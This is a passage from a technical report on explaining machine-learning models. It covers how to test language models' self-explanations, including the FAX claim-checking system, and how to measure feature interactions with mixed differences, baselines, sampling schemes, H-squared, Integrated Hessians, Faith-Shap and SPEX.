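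The benefit may not extend to open-ended prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on such prompts, using five predictor models ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help the predictors. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

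### An objection to changing the input

In July 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable* argued that existing faithfulness tests, many of which change a model's input, do not suit self-explanations. The paper excludes prediction tests in a footnote, so its objection applies to them only indirectly, because they also compare a model's answers to different inputs.

Part of the objection is that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a changed answer need not be due to the changed input. Repeated runs can measure this random variation. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which uses the same measure of gain, notes that a model's consistency limits how well anyone can predict it. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by asking each question many times. A predictor that always gave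 the most likely answer would reach a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were about 35%, so random variation explains less than half of the shortfall.

Removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so a model may respond differently to two questions that look alike to a person. Mayne and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt with Qwen3-32B on three datasets and found gains of 26–30%, with no significant difference between versions. The versions changed only the role assigned to the model, for example from physician to cardiologist, so a tester would have to check the effects of commas and spacing separately.

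*From Plausible to Actionable* also objects to tests that delete or mask parts of the input. A model may still predict a sentiment after all the words expressing it are removed, or refuse to answer because the text has become unnatural. Using existing rows of data avoids most unnatural inputs. The paper accepts, however, that an unchanged prediction can count against an explanation. If a model explains its answer by citing certain words but gives the same answer without them, the explanation has probably misidentified the basis of the answer. The exception is an input where other words are enough to produce the same answer, as in the loan model where either condition is enough.

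Masking tests also often assume that each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified. The assumption is false if two features interact. Changing the features separately and together tests whether their contributions are independent, so it doesn't require assuming that they are.

Other parts of the objection remain. Asking for an explanation can change the model's decision, so the test's results may not hold when nobody asks for one. Correct predictions also cannot prove that the explanation describes how the model reasons. For example, someone who believed that the bank's model required both conditions would correctly predict all four decisions even if the model actually added their effects.

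### Checking each claim by querying the model

A prediction test evaluates an explanation as a whole. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents FAX, a system that checks the separate claims in an explanation before the user reads it. In FAX, a language model explains the decisions of another model, the target. It collects evidence with tools such as SHAP, writes a draft and splits the draft into claims. If a claim is based on a tool that can mislead or on the language model's own background knowledge, FAX plans up to three queries to the target.

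A query either edits the input and returns the target's decision, or searches for an edit that changes the decision. A result that contradicts the claim refutes it, and a result that agrees with the claim corroborates it. The claim is inconclusive if the edit was invalid or the result unclear. FAX then keeps corroborated claims, removes or rewrites refuted ones, and omits inconclusive ones or marks them as uncertain.

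Kim and colleagues tested FAX mainly on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They trained three models to play it, one that seeks diamonds, one that hoards items and one that avoids attacking monsters. A draft explanation might be that the player made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritizing iron. FAX can test this by removing the iron from the game state and checking whether the player still makes the pickaxe.

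To score an explanation, a language model derived five predictions from it, each giving an edit to the state and the action that should follow. The target then ran on the edited states. Across 41 scenarios, 46% of the predictions from FAX's explanations were correct, compared with 17% for FAX without its checking step and 20% for the best other method, a dashboard that displays the output of several explanation tools. A language model rated the unchecked explanations just as fluent and informative as the checked ones.

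Rewriting alone did not produce the gain. When Kim and colleagues had the language model reflect on the same drafts without querying the target, its revised explanations scored 18%, the same as the unrevised drafts. FAX scored 40% in this comparison, which used a fresh set of predictions. They did not test a version that made as many queries without aiming them at particular claims, so part of the gain may come from having more examples of the target's behaviour. With checking, the system processed about 2.6 times as much text as without it.

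On familiar data, the same kind of scoring can reward background knowledge. Kim and colleagues also explained models that predict diabetes, reoffending and credit risk, where a random explanation would score about 0.5. A language model with no access to these models scored 0.74, and FAX scored 0.70. Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset, such as glucose for diabetes, and retrained the models. FAX scored 0.71 on the retrained models, while the language model without access fell to 0.60 according to the paper's tables, or 0.68 according to its text. The fall came mainly from the reoffending data, where general knowledge suggests that prior crimes matter, but the retrained model no longer received them as an input. On diabetes, the language model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.79.

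FAX treats a claim as refuted if removing a supposedly critical feature leaves the decision unchanged. This rule can go wrong when features interact. In the loan model where either low income or high debt is enough for refusal, an applicant with both is still refused if only one is corrected. Tested one at a time, both features would appear irrelevant, although together they account for the refusal. In the model that requires both conditions for refusal, lowering the debt brings approval. This would support the claim that high debt caused the refusal, but the explanation would omit that high debt has no effect on the decision for someone with a high income.

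Testing a pair of features at one set of values takes four outputs. The original input supplies one, and the other three come from queries that change the first feature, the second feature, and both together. The language model has to choose these queries. A claim about three features needs eight outputs, so it takes seven queries. In Crafter, the editing tool also returns the value that the target assigns to each action, so FAX could compare scores as well as decisions.

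Kim and colleagues caution that "verified" does not mean correct everywhere. FAX tests only the claims in its draft, so it can miss a feature that the draft leaves out. Each result also holds only for the edited inputs. Likewise, the four scores in the loan example describe only one applicant at two incomes and two levels of debt.

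## Measuring an interaction by changing features separately and together

Four scores were enough to test the claim about income and debt because it included the values to swap in. Most tests start without such values, so the analyst has to choose them, along with the output to measure and the cases to average over. Each choice can change the size of the measured interaction, and some can change its sign.

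### The four runs

1. Choose an input to explain, two of its features and an output, such as a risk score.
2. Take replacement values for the two features from a fixed baseline or from another row of the data, called a background row.
3. Run the model on the original input, on a version with the first feature replaced, on one with the second replaced, and on one with both replaced.
4. Take the mixed difference: original − first replaced − second replaced + both replaced.
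5. Repeat with other background rows and average the results.

Suppose a bank's model adds 2 points of risk when income is below 25,000 and debt is above 20,000, and nothing otherwise. An applicant earns 18,000 and owes 30,000. The table shows the test with three invented background rows.

| Background row | Original | Income replaced | Debt replaced | Both replaced | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
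| Income 45,000, debt 3,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Income 20,000, debt 5,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income 60,000, debt 40,000 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The second person also has a low income, so swapping incomes changes nothing. Swapping debts with the third person changes nothing either, because both have a high debt. The average of the three comparisons is 0.67 points, which matches none of them. This average depends both on the model and on how many people in the data resemble the applicant.

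The average also depends on which background rows are picked. Oh measured this variation on six datasets with six kinds of model, for the interaction between one feature and all the others together. With 10 rows, the standard deviation of the estimate was 25% of the feature's total effect. It fell to 8% with 100 rows and 3% with 500.

This version of the test keeps the applicant's other entries fixed and varies the replacement values, so it describes how the model treats one applicant. Gao and Sun instead set the two features to chosen values, such as every combination of 12 incomes and 12 debts, and take the other features from many real rows. Their version describes the model's average behaviour across the data.

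### Three features

For three features a, b and c, the test needs eight runs. Write F(ab) for the output when a and b keep their values and c is replaced, and so on. The three-way interaction is

F(abc) − F(ab) − F(ac) − F(bc) + F(a) + F(b) + F(c) − F(none).

This is the mixed difference of a and b when c is present, minus their mixed difference when c is absent. For the model that returns 1 only when an image has a cat's ears, nose and fur, F(abc) is 1 and the other seven terms are 0, so the result is 1. For x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, with all three features changed from 0 to 1, the result is 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. Every pair interacts in that formula, but there is no additional interaction among all three features.

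*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for measuring an interaction among any number of features. One runs the model on every combination of kept and replaced features, adds the outputs where an even number of features were replaced, and subtracts the rest. For ten features, this takes 1,024 runs.

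The result of testing two features also depends on the state of the other features. For example, the mixed difference for the ears and nose is 1 with the fur and 0 without it. The Shapley interaction index averages these two values and gives 0.5. All three numbers are correct, so analysts should report which state they used.

### How the baseline moves the answer

Take the model f = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25. With (0, 2), it is 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1. The model and the input are the same each time. For a product with coefficient β, Fumagalli and colleagues give the general result as

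β(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the baseline values. The interaction therefore grows with the distance from the baseline, changes sign when one feature crosses it, and disappears if either feature already has its baseline value.

With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the remaining 0.75 of the output is in other terms. Functional ANOVA, a technique from statistics, splits a prediction into a constant, a main effect for each feature, an interaction for each pair, and an interaction for each larger group, up to all the features together. The part for a group is the output with only those features present, minus the parts for all the smaller groups within it, including the constant. The parts add up to the prediction.

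| Part of the prediction for (1, 1) | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 |
| Main effect of x₁ | 0 | 0.25 |
| Main effect of x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

If both features start at zero, changing either one alone has no effect, so the whole output comes from the interaction. If they start at 0.5, raising x₁ alone adds 0.25 because x₂ is not zero. We can therefore measure how much of a prediction comes from the interaction only after choosing a baseline.

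Some features have a natural baseline, such as zero missed payments. For others, the analyst has to pick one that suits the question. A refused applicant might want a comparison with someone the bank barely accepted, while an auditor might prefer the average customer.

### How the output scale moves the answer

Many classifiers add up evidence as log-odds, then convert the total into a probability. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it doesn't. The next table shows a model in which one feature adds 1 to the log-odds and another adds 2.

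| Output | Neither | First alone | Second alone | Both | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 | −0.159 |

The effects add exactly in log-odds but not in probability. As a probability approaches 1, the same increase in log-odds raises it by less, so the feature added second seems to have a smaller effect. Similarly, the threshold in the loan example made the features interact in the decision even though their effects on the score added.

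Rates behave the same way. If one factor doubles an insurance claim rate of 0.1 and another triples it, the four rates are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Their mixed difference is 0.2, but the mixed difference of their logarithms is 0. Gao and Sun test the logarithm of the claim rate because the factors in an insurer's tariff are added on that scale.

The right scale depends on the question. An applicant who wants to know how two changes would affect the model's predicted chance of default needs the probability. Someone who claims that the model has learned a special rule for a combination of features should use the log-odds, because converting log-odds to probabilities could by itself create an apparent interaction. Oh's experiments on classifiers use the probability of the predicted class, whereas Gao and Sun's use log-odds, so the sizes of their interactions are not comparable.

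### Averages that cancel

Suppose low income and high debt together add 2 points beyond their separate effects for tenants, and subtract 2 points for homeowners. If the data contain equal numbers of each, the average interaction is zero even though income and debt interact for everyone. Gao and Sun point out that this happens with any term xⱼxₖxₗ if the average of xₗ is zero. Their method averages over rows before measuring the interaction, so it treats xⱼ and xₖ as not interacting in such a model.

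Oh's random forest for medical insurance charges comes close to this. The interaction between smoking and the person's other features averaged +$7,198 among smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and −$8,804 among smokers below 30. An equal mix of the two groups would average about −$800, which is far from the average for either group.

Partial dependence plots, a common way to show a model's behaviour, can hide interactions because they show the average prediction as one feature changes and the others vary as in the data. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger et al., 2026) uses an artificial model of power consumption in which the time of day affects consumption differently on weekdays and weekends. The partial dependence curve for the time of day blends the two patterns. An individual conditional expectation plot shows the difference by drawing a separate curve for each row of data.

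One remedy is to average the absolute values of the mixed differences, and Oh computes both this and the ordinary average. Using absolute values keeps positive and negative interactions from cancelling, but it also keeps errors from cancelling. A random forest's predictions change in steps, so individual background rows can show small interactions even for features whose effects essentially add. Splitting the results by a third feature, such as housing or body-mass index, avoids both problems if the analyst can guess which feature to use.

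### Three ways to replace a feature

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, distinguish three ways to fill the place of a missing feature.

- **A fixed value**, such as zero or an empty token. The analyst can repeat the test exactly, but the model may never have seen such an input and may behave erratically.
- **Independent draws**, which take the missing values from the data without regard to the features that remain. Researchers also call these marginal or interventional.
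- **Conditional draws**, which take the missing values only from cases that fit the remaining features. If debt stays at 30,000, the replacement incomes come from people who owe about that much. Another name for these is observational.

Independent and conditional draws give the same result if the features are unrelated. If the features are correlated, one method can show an interaction where the other shows none. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the model f = x₁, which does not depend on x₂. In its data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table gives the model's average output for the input (1, 1).

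| Features kept | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed difference | 0 | −0.5 |

When only x₂ is kept, a conditional draw must also set x₁ to 1, because the data contain no other case. The output rises to 1 as if the model used x₂. Keeping x₁ too adds nothing, so the two features look like substitutes. The −0.5 correctly describes the information in the data, where either feature reveals the other, but it misdescribes the model, which has no term for x₂ and therefore no interaction.

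Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same result for any linear model of two correlated, normally distributed features that both affect the output. Functional ANOVA gives the pair an interaction under conditional draws, even though the formula is a plain sum. The interaction is exactly zero under fixed values or independent draws.

### Inputs that could not exist

Independent draws have a different weakness, which is that they can combine feature values that don't occur together in real data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished school before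 they were born. A model still returns predictions for such cases, even though it has learned nothing about them.

Hooker and Mentch show where these numbers come from. They generated data in which the outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, with x₂ irrelevant but correlated with x₁ at 0.9, and trained random forests on 200 points. Near the data, the forest's predictions followed x₁. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, they depended on both features. A decision tree can make predictions in these corners only by extending them from regions where it has data, and different trees extend from different regions.

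This affects the four-run test because the versions with one feature replaced often fall in those corners. The forest's prediction depends on x₂ in one region but not in another, which is an interaction by definition. Reporting this interaction would be correct, but it would affect few real predictions.

In a larger simulation, Hooker and Mentch made the outcome a weighted sum of ten features. Two of the features had a correlation of 0.9 and the same weight as three others. Shuffling made the correlated pair look more important than those three in random forests and neural networks, but not in linear models. A linear model extends its formula correctly into regions without data, so this error occurs only when features are correlated and the model is flexible.

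### Whether to respect correlations

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent draws. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers typed into the program. Changing the income entry leaves the debt entry alone, even though a change in real income may well change a person's debts. Because the entries cause the program's output, they study the program by changing one entry while the others keep their usual distribution. On this view, entering a pregnant man is a legitimate way to find out what the program computes, even though the combination is odd.

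One argument for conditional draws is that a model's behaviour matters only on inputs it will receive in use. A bank's model, for example, will never score impossible applicants, so its behaviour on them is irrelevant to anyone it does score. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland took this position for risk management and argued that independent draws can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

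*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that independent and conditional draws each cause problems for single-feature scores. Whenever groups of features are dependent, independent draws test the classifier on mixtures that do not follow the distribution of real programs. With conditional draws, adding redundant copies of a feature until there are m versions divides its score by m. Conditional draws can also give a nonzero score to a feature the classifier never uses, and the sign of that score can reverse when the dataset changes.

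Chen and colleagues tried to settle the matter by considering what the explanation is for, and ran one experiment for each side. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans and let each applicant "improve" up to ten features by setting them to their averages, in order of their scores. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when the scores came from independent draws. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's score from independent draws is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average.

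To show where conditional scores help, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by scores from independent draws. A biologist could also keep the independent draws and change the model, because a form of regression that spreads weight over correlated genes spread the credit similarly.

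Both experiments scored single features in models without interactions. Janzing and colleagues have the better argument on whether a model combines two features, because a test that finds an interaction in f = x₁, which uses only one feature, cannot answer that question. The objection about impossible inputs is still valid, but it concerns how much an interaction matters. An analyst can address it by checking whether the result holds when the altered inputs are limited to realistic ones.

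When Oh switched from independent to conditional draws, the ranking of features stayed similar for medical insurance (a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 means identical order) but changed considerably for California house prices (0.47–0.58). The largest changes affected strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude. Oh recommends reporting both versions in such cases.

Several methods try to keep the inputs realistic. Borgonovo and colleagues predict one feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors between rows, and add them back to the predictions. They first convert every feature to a scale on which its values follow a bell curve, so that the new values stay within the range of the data. Accumulated local effects, a method by Apley and Zhu, makes only small changes. For example, it takes the rows in which income is already close to 20,000 and measures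 how the prediction changes when income goes from 19,000 to 21,000.

Heiß and colleagues use these small changes to test for interactions. If income does not interact with any other feature, the same small step from the same starting income changes every prediction by the same amount. If the change differs between rows with the same income, income must interact with another feature. For x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, the slope in x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂, so among rows with the same x₁ it varies only with x₂.

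This test gives the right answer for f = x₁, whose slope is 1 in every row, and it avoids impossible combinations of features, such as a pregnant man. It still needs people with similar incomes and different debts. If income and debt are so closely correlated that the data include hardly any such people, there is little to compare. Heiß and colleagues report that their method has trouble with strong correlations.

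### Friedman's H-squared

An analyst who wants to rank all the pairs in a model needs one number for each. In *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu build it from partial dependence. Let Fⱼₖ be the average prediction when the two features take given values, and let Fⱼ and Fₖ be the averages when only one of them does, all shifted to have a mean of zero. Then

H² = sum of (Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ)² / sum of Fⱼₖ²,

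with both sums taken over the rows of the data. The numerator measures what remains after removing the two main effects, and the denominator measures how much the two features move the average prediction altogether. H-squared is therefore the share of their joint effect that does not add.

For example, in the interaction table from the start of this report, we can remove the main effects by subtracting each cell's row average and column average from its value, then adding the average of the whole table, 103.3.

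| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| x₁ = 2 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| x₁ = 3 | −13.3 | +13.3 |

The mixed difference between the first and last rows is still 40, so removing the main effects did not change the interaction. The average square of these numbers is 88.9, and the average squared deviation in the original table is 388.9. With every cell weighted equally, H-squared is 88.9/388.9, or about 0.23.

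Dividing by the size of the joint effect can rank a negligible interaction above a substantial one. Gao and Sun consider the model 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + εx₃x₄, where each feature is −1 or 1 and ε is tiny. For x₁ and x₂, the average square of the interaction is 1 and that of the main effect is 100, so H-squared is 1/101. x₃ and x₄ have no main effects, so their interaction is their whole joint effect and H-squared is 1, however small ε is.

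Gao and Sun also prove that H-squared ranks the pair with the larger interaction lower exactly when that pair's main effects are larger, relative to its interaction, than the other pair's are. Such cases are common because features that interact often have large main effects too, while fitted models contain weak accidental interactions between irrelevant features. On the same boosted-tree models, the top 15 pairs contained 48% of the true interactions when they ranked pairs by H-squared and 88% when they ranked by the numerator alone.

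Friedman and Popescu noted that H-squared does not necessarily reflect how important an interaction is to the model, and they proposed dividing by the total variation of the model's predictions instead. This total is the same for every pair of features, so dividing by it keeps the pairs in order of interaction size. The original version is still useful for checking whether most of two features' joint effect comes from their interaction.

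A single number also doesn't show the shape of the interaction. In French motor insurance data, the strongest interaction Gao and Sun found was between vehicle age and brand. Most of it came from new cars of a brand coded B12, for which the model predicted 2.3 times the claim rate that the separate effects of age and brand would give. Someone who saw only the score might think that cars of different brands age differently.

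Ranking every pair takes a lot of computation. Fifty features make 1,225 pairs, and Gao and Sun's procedure, which used a 12-by-12 grid for each pair, made about 1.7 billion predictions in about four minutes on one graphics processor. Oh reduces the work by first testing each feature against all the others together, then testing pairs only among the 12 features that interact most. With 50 features, this took 4 seconds per input instead of 41.

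### Integrated Hessians

For a neural network, we can use second derivatives instead of running the model separately for every pair of features. As the changes in two features approach zero, the mixed difference divided by the product of the two changes approaches the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which measures how the slope in one feature changes as the other increases. The Hessian is the table of these derivatives for all pairs, and standard software can compute it for many features at once.

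A second derivative describes a model's behavior only very close to the input. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise. The output is flat around each of the four possible inputs, so every second derivative there is zero, even though the mixed difference between both features off and both on is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

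Their method, Integrated Hessians, looks along the whole straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. It extends Integrated Gradients, which scores a single feature by averaging its slope along that line and multiplying by how far the feature moved. Janizek and colleagues apply this calculation to its own result, asking how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

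The scores for all pairs, including each feature paired with itself, add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. In the example above, the method gives a negative interaction when both features are on, which explains why the output is low again.

Γ can differ from the mixed difference. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere and the integral of αβ is 1/4, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are each 0.25. The remaining 0.5 is split between Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂, which Janizek and colleagues interpret as main effects. But neither feature has any effect alone with this baseline, so the mixed difference assigns the full 1 to the interaction. The two methods also use different inputs, since the mixed difference depends on the corners where only one feature has changed, and these are not on the line from the baseline to the input.

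Methods based on second derivatives need an extra step for networks built from ReLUs. The graph of a ReLU is two straight lines that meet at a bend, and the graph of a ReLU network is likewise made of flat pieces. The slope is constant on each piece, so the second derivative is zero there, and it does not exist at the bends. The ReLU of x₁ + x₂ had a mixed difference of 2 when both features went from −1 to 1, but a method based on second derivatives detects no interaction because the interaction comes entirely from the bend.

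Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth curve called SoftPlus,

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)),

and do not retrain. The curve spreads the bend over a short distance, where the second derivative is positive. At z = 0, where a ReLU returns 0, SoftPlus returns 0.69 if β is 1 and 0.07 if β is 10. A larger β therefore stays closer to the original network, but the bend becomes sharper and the calculation needs more points along the line to catch it. They cite a proof by Dombrowski and colleagues that the replacement barely changes a network's outputs. Since the explanation is strictly of the smoothed network, it makes sense to compare the two networks' outputs on the inputs of interest.

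Integrated Hessians saves the most time when there are many features. Janizek and colleagues estimated that even an approximate Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours to compute for 1,000 inputs with 500 features, whereas Integrated Hessians remained practical. With few features, it was slower than the alternatives.

They used it to compare two sentiment models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a language model, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence and had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". The scores fit the two predictions, but the negation explanation is easy to accept because readers already know what "not bad" means. Running each model on the sentence with "not" removed, with "bad" removed and with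 both removed would test that explanation more directly.

### What a result establishes

With fixed values or independent draws, a poor choice of baseline can hide an interaction but cannot create one on the chosen output scale. A nonzero result therefore proves that the model combines the two features, if it exceeds rounding error and any randomness in the model. Conditional draws can give a nonzero result even when the model does not combine the features, as the −0.5 for f = x₁ shows.

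A zero is weaker evidence, as two of the three background rows in the loan example showed. Testing more values and looking at the separate results before averaging them reduces the chance of missing an interaction.

For the loan applicant, the comparison with the first background row shows that, with the other entries unchanged, lowering income from 45,000 to 18,000 and raising debt from 3,000 to 30,000 together adds 2 points to this model's risk score, while either change alone adds nothing. This result would hold even if income and debt had no connection with default.

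## Predicting the model's response to combinations it has not been tested on

The four-run test handles one pair of features at a time, and a 200-word film review contains 19,900 pairs. An analyst can instead fit a formula that includes both single features and combinations, then check whether it predicts the model's output for masks left out of the fit.

### Fitting on some masks and testing on others

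1. Choose an input, an output and a baseline.
2. Draw a sample of masks at random and run the model on each.
3. Fit a surrogate to the results. It has a constant, a coefficient for each feature and a coefficient for each joint term, which counts only when the mask keeps every feature in the term.
4. Draw new masks, predict the output for each with the surrogate, and run the model to get the actual outputs.
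5. Calculate R² on the new masks:

R² = 1 − sum of (actual − predicted)² / sum of (actual − average)².

An R² of 1 means every prediction was exact. A surrogate that always predicts the average output scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score.

The new masks are necessary because a surrogate with enough terms can match almost any set of outputs it is fitted to. For ten features, a surrogate with a constant, single terms, pairs and triples has 176 coefficients. It could usually match the outputs of 150 masks exactly, even if those outputs were random numbers, but it would then fail on new masks. If adding joint terms raises R² on new masks by more than chance would, the effects of the features do not simply add.

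### What a high score can hide

The table shows the best-fitting surrogates for the earlier model that returns 1 only when an image has a cat's ears, nose and fur. Each fit uses all eight masks, so the scores are the highest that each kind of surrogate can reach.

| Features kept | Masks | Model | Single terms | Single and pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| One | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
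| Two | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| R² | | | 3/7 | 6/7 |

With pair terms, R² is about 0.86, and rounding the predictions gives the right answer for every mask. But each pair interacts only when the third feature is present, and the pair terms help because that feature is present in half the masks. An analyst who was satisfied with 0.86 would report three pairwise interactions and miss the actual rule.

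Tests on random masks can also miss the effect of a combination of words, because the masks rarely keep all of them. Suppose a model adds 1 point for one word and another point when ten other words are all present. Only one mask in 1,024 keeps all ten. A surrogate with a single term for the first word would have an R² of 0.996 over all masks, but it would miss half of the model's output on the original, unmasked text.

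### Two exact formulas for the same function

Even a perfect score does not settle which interactions to report. Let x be 1 for a feature the mask keeps and 0 for one it removes. The cat model is then a single joint term,

x₁x₂x₃.

Now let z be +1 for a feature the mask keeps and −1 for one it removes. The same model is

(1 + z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃) / 8.

This formula has eight terms, each with a coefficient of 1/8. When the mask keeps every feature, all eight terms are positive and add up to 1. For any other mask, four are positive and four are negative, so they add up to 0. This is the Fourier form, and its terms are called parity terms because the sign of each depends on whether the mask removes an even or odd number of the features in that term.

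The Fourier form also explains the scores in the table. Parity terms are uncorrelated across the eight masks, so each of the seven that vary accounts for one-seventh of the variation. The three single terms together account for 3/7 of it, and adding the three pairs brings the total to 6/7.

Neither form is always shorter. If a model returns 1 when the mask keeps an odd number of three features, the Fourier form needs a constant and one parity term, while the first form needs seven joint terms.

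Testing predictions cannot distinguish the two formulas for the cat model, because both give the same output for every mask. One analyst could report a single interaction and another could report four (three pairs and a triple), and both would be right about the output. Mixed differences are also the same under both formulas. The list of interactions therefore depends partly on the form chosen, so an analyst should state which form the list uses.

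### Faith-Shap

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *FAITH-SHAP*, built an interaction index for this kind of prediction. The analyst chooses the highest order of interaction to include, and the scores are the coefficients of the joint-term surrogate that fits best up to that order. If v(T) is the output when the mask keeps the features in T, the scores minimize

sum over all masks T of μ(T) · (v(T) − sum of the scores of all allowed groups within T)².

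The weight μ is extremely large for the mask that keeps no features and the mask that keeps all of them, so the scores must account exactly for the difference between those two outputs. For any other mask, which keeps t of the n features, the weight is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose t − 1 items from n − 2. If the analyst scores only single features, the scores are ordinary Shapley values.

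Shapley values are popular partly because they are the only scores for single features that meet four natural requirements. For example, a feature that never affects the output must score zero, and the scores must add up to the total change in output. Many sets of interaction scores meet the same requirements, so earlier indices added a further rule to obtain a unique answer. The Shapley interaction index's rule prevents its scores from adding up to the total, and the Shapley-Taylor index's rule assigns all the larger interactions to the highest order allowed. Tsai and colleagues instead required the best fit, and proved that only one index meets both this condition and the four requirements.

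The next table shows the three indices for the cat model, with pairs as the highest order. The R² in the last column comes from adding up the scores of all the groups that each mask keeps.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | −6.62 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.81 |

The Shapley interaction index does badly because its scores are not designed to add up to a prediction. Faith-Shap scores slightly below the 6/7 of the earlier surrogate because it has to match two of the masks exactly. Its coefficient of −1/6 for each feature partly corrects the pair terms, which predict too much when only two features are present. Coefficients that predict well together may not describe what each feature does, so the negative value does not mean that having ears makes the model less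 likely to return 1.

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) used *shapiq*, a Python package for computing interaction scores, to measure how an explanation's fit to the model changes with interaction order. They measured fit by an R² with Shapley weights, on problems small enough to run the model on every mask. In machine learning applications, explanations that included pairs fitted much better than those with only single features. Faith-Shap's fit improved with every further order, as expected, because it optimizes this measure, but the fit of other indices did not always improve.

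They also tested an artificial function with one interaction and found that an explanation of a given order fitted worse as the interaction involved more features. This happens because a model that requires five features together has 31 non-constant parity terms of equal size in its Fourier form, and single features and pairs account for only 15 of them. These experiments used the same complete set of masks for fitting and scoring, so they show how much of a function each order can express, but not whether a small sample of masks is enough to find the right terms.

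### SPEX and inputs with many features

Methods that try every combination become impractical beyond about 20 features. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extended the approach to about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few parity terms are large and that those terms involve few features. SPEX works as follows:

1. It runs the model on 256 masks chosen so that the parity terms fall into 256 groups, and calculates the sum of each group. Because few terms are large, many groups contain only one of them.
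2. It repeats the runs after switching a chosen set of features from kept to masked or the reverse. A switch flips the sign of a term if the set contains an odd number of the term's features. The pattern of flips over many such sets reveals which features the term contains.
3. It takes these sets from an error-correcting code, a technique for sending messages over noisy channels. This lets it read the pattern even when smaller terms in the group disturb some of the signs.
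4. It subtracts each term it has found from the other sums that include it. This can leave another large term alone in its group, so the search repeats.

Kang and colleagues used three groupings and set the code to handle combinations of up to about five features. With these settings, SPEX needed 16,128 model calls for inputs with 8–11 features and 43,008 for inputs with 974–1,992 features. The number of calls grows slowly because the number of switches needed rises with the logarithm of the input length.

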